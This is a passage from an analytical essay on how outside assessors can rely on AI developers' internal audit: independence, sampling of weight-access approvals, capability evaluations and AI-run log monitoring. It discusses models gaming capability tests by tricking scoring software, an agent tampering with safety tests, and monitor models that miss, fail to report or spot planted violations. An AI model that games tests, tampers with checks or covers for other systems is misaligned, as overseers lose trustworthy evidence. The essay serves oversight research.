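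Internal auditors are likely to face the most pressure just before a release. If their approval were a condition of the release, they would be making a management decision that they couldn't then audit objectively. They can send their findings directly to the board, which can stop the release. An outsider can look for signs of pressure by comparing drafts with final reports. For example, if Monday's draft recorded that staff had skipped 6 of 40 tests, Thursday's final report described testing as "largely complete", and the company released the model on Friday, the outsider should ask who wanted the change.

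The outsider also has to find out whether the internal auditors can speak freely, which is a particular concern after the dismissals at OpenAI.

### Method

An outsider should expect to see an audit plan, written procedures, working papers and some review of internal audit's own quality. A new internal audit function may not have had an outside quality review yet, in which case the outsider would need to read more of its working papers.

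The plan can go out of date quickly. A yearly risk assessment is only the minimum, and Gomez and colleagues note that the IIA's guidance recommends reviewing it at least every quarter in organisations that change fast, as AI developers do. They also describe rapid reviews, which give limited assurance on an unexpected risk within six to eight weeks. Even these may take up to half of the 110 days or so between major releases.

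Audit findings can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the AI Assurance Levels, recommends that outside auditors attach conditions to their findings and withdraw them automatically when the conditions no longer hold. Internal auditors could do the same. For example, a finding that a monitoring system works could lapse when the company changes the model that does the monitoring. Outsiders who had relied on the finding would then know to stop relying on it.

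### Three findings, graded for reliance

Suppose a developer's internal audit function passes all three tests, and an outside assessor is deciding how much to rely on three of its findings.

**Staff followed the approval rules for access to the weights.** The assessor can rely heavily on this finding. The internal auditors checked 60 of the 800 accounts that can copy the model's weights and confirmed that two people had approved each one beforehand. This check takes little judgement, and the assessor can repeat it for 15 of the accounts in an afternoon.

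The assessor should still check that the list of 800 accounts came from the computer system that holds the weights. A list taken from the approval records would leave out any account that nobody had approved. The sample was also small enough that, if eight of the 800 accounts had no approval, the auditors had about a 53% chance of missing all eight. A simple program could compare all 800 accounts with the approval records, so the assessor might prefer to run that comparison itself. Even if every account had been approved, the approvers might not have had good reasons, and a spy might still be able to steal the weights without an account.

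**The capability tests drew out the model's full ability.** The assessor can rely on internal audit for the records behind this finding, but not for the conclusion. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

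In a made-up example, a model attempts 100 long tasks. It completes 30 honestly, fails 30, and passes the other 40 by tricking the scoring software. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 30% figure understates the model's ability if it could have done the 40 tasks honestly, and the 70% figure overstates it if the model cheated because it couldn't do them.

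If the developer's policy required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them according to two of METR's three figures, but not the third, 11.3 hours. Internal auditors could confirm every transcript and calculation behind that third figure without settling whether the policy requires the safeguards.

The assessor could use the internal auditors' work as evidence that the record of attempts is complete. After reclassifying some of the attempts itself, it could also use their work as evidence that staff applied a written definition of cheating consistently. It would have to decide for itself how to count the cheating and whether the developer had tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of just validating the company's. ITPro reports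 that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

**The release decision followed company policy.** The assessor should rely very little on this finding. The policy lists the required steps and the records show when each one happened, but the internal auditors are judging the people with the most influence over their careers. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and tell the board afterwards. The board has to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other developers already create.

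The assessor can use internal audit's file to find the relevant minutes, test results and emails, but it should read them itself and interview the people involved. If internal audit had found that the executives broke the policy, the assessor could give the report more weight, because employees rarely gain from wrongly accusing their chief executive.

Anthropic already plans to have outsiders do part of this work. About once a year, it commissions a third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Because the review covers only procedure, the reviewers could establish that the executives received a risk report before approving a model, but they wouldn't assess whether the report was right.

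### Internal audit by the developer's own models

A developer could also have its own models do much of the auditing. Anthropic plans to do something like this once its models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It would collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's published principles for its models.

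The attraction is scale. Suppose the logs contain a million entries, and 50 of them show an AI agent tampering with a safety test. People who read 1% of the entries at random, at 30 seconds each, would need about 83 hours and would have a

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395, or about 40%,

chance of seeing at least one of the 50. A model can read all million entries. If it can recognise this kind of tampering and is willing to report it, it will almost certainly find some.

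But the model that reads the logs may have the same flaws as the agent that did the tampering, especially if the company trained them in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it doesn't recognise the tampering or doesn't report it. It then has about an 80% chance of catching the problem. This is still twice as good as the human readers, so scale makes up for a good deal. But running a thousand more copies of the model wouldn't improve on 80%. Adding the human readers would reduce the chance of missing everything from 20% to

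0.2 × 0.605 ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

If people read 5% of the entries, the chance falls to about 1.5%, but reading them takes more than 400 hours. These figures assume that people would recognise the tampering when they saw it, and that no person or AI system had deleted the entries.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and also be good at manipulating evidence. If that happens, it wants developers to consider carefully whether much of their key evidence is suspect.

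The tests for human auditors don't fit a model very well. A model has no shares and can't lose its job, but the managers whose work it audits may control its training and instructions. An outsider can measure some of its competence by planting violations in a copy of the logs. If the model finds all 40 planted violations, the outsider can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 7% of similar ones. The model might still miss kinds of violation that the outsider didn't think of, or it might have recognised the planted ones as a test.

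An outsider who wanted to rely on the model's work would have to read the model's instructions itself, because a manager could hide a lot by telling the model to ignore "routine" restarts. It would also need people to reread a random sample of the entries the model had cleared. Running another developer's model over the same logs would be better than running a second copy of the first, but the two developers' models might still share some flaws, since developers train their models on much of the same text. The outsider would also have to compare the logs with records that the AI systems can't alter, such as a separate meter of computing use.

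Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also summarise information too sensitive to show to outside auditors. The auditors couldn't check the summary against the original, but they could choose the model themselves and test it first on similar documents they are allowed to read.

Outsiders can most easily rely on AI-run checks for tasks like comparing 800 accounts with their approvals, because an ordinary program can confirm the result. If one of the developer's models concludes that another isn't hiding its abilities, an ordinary program can't confirm that, so outsiders need to run their own tests.
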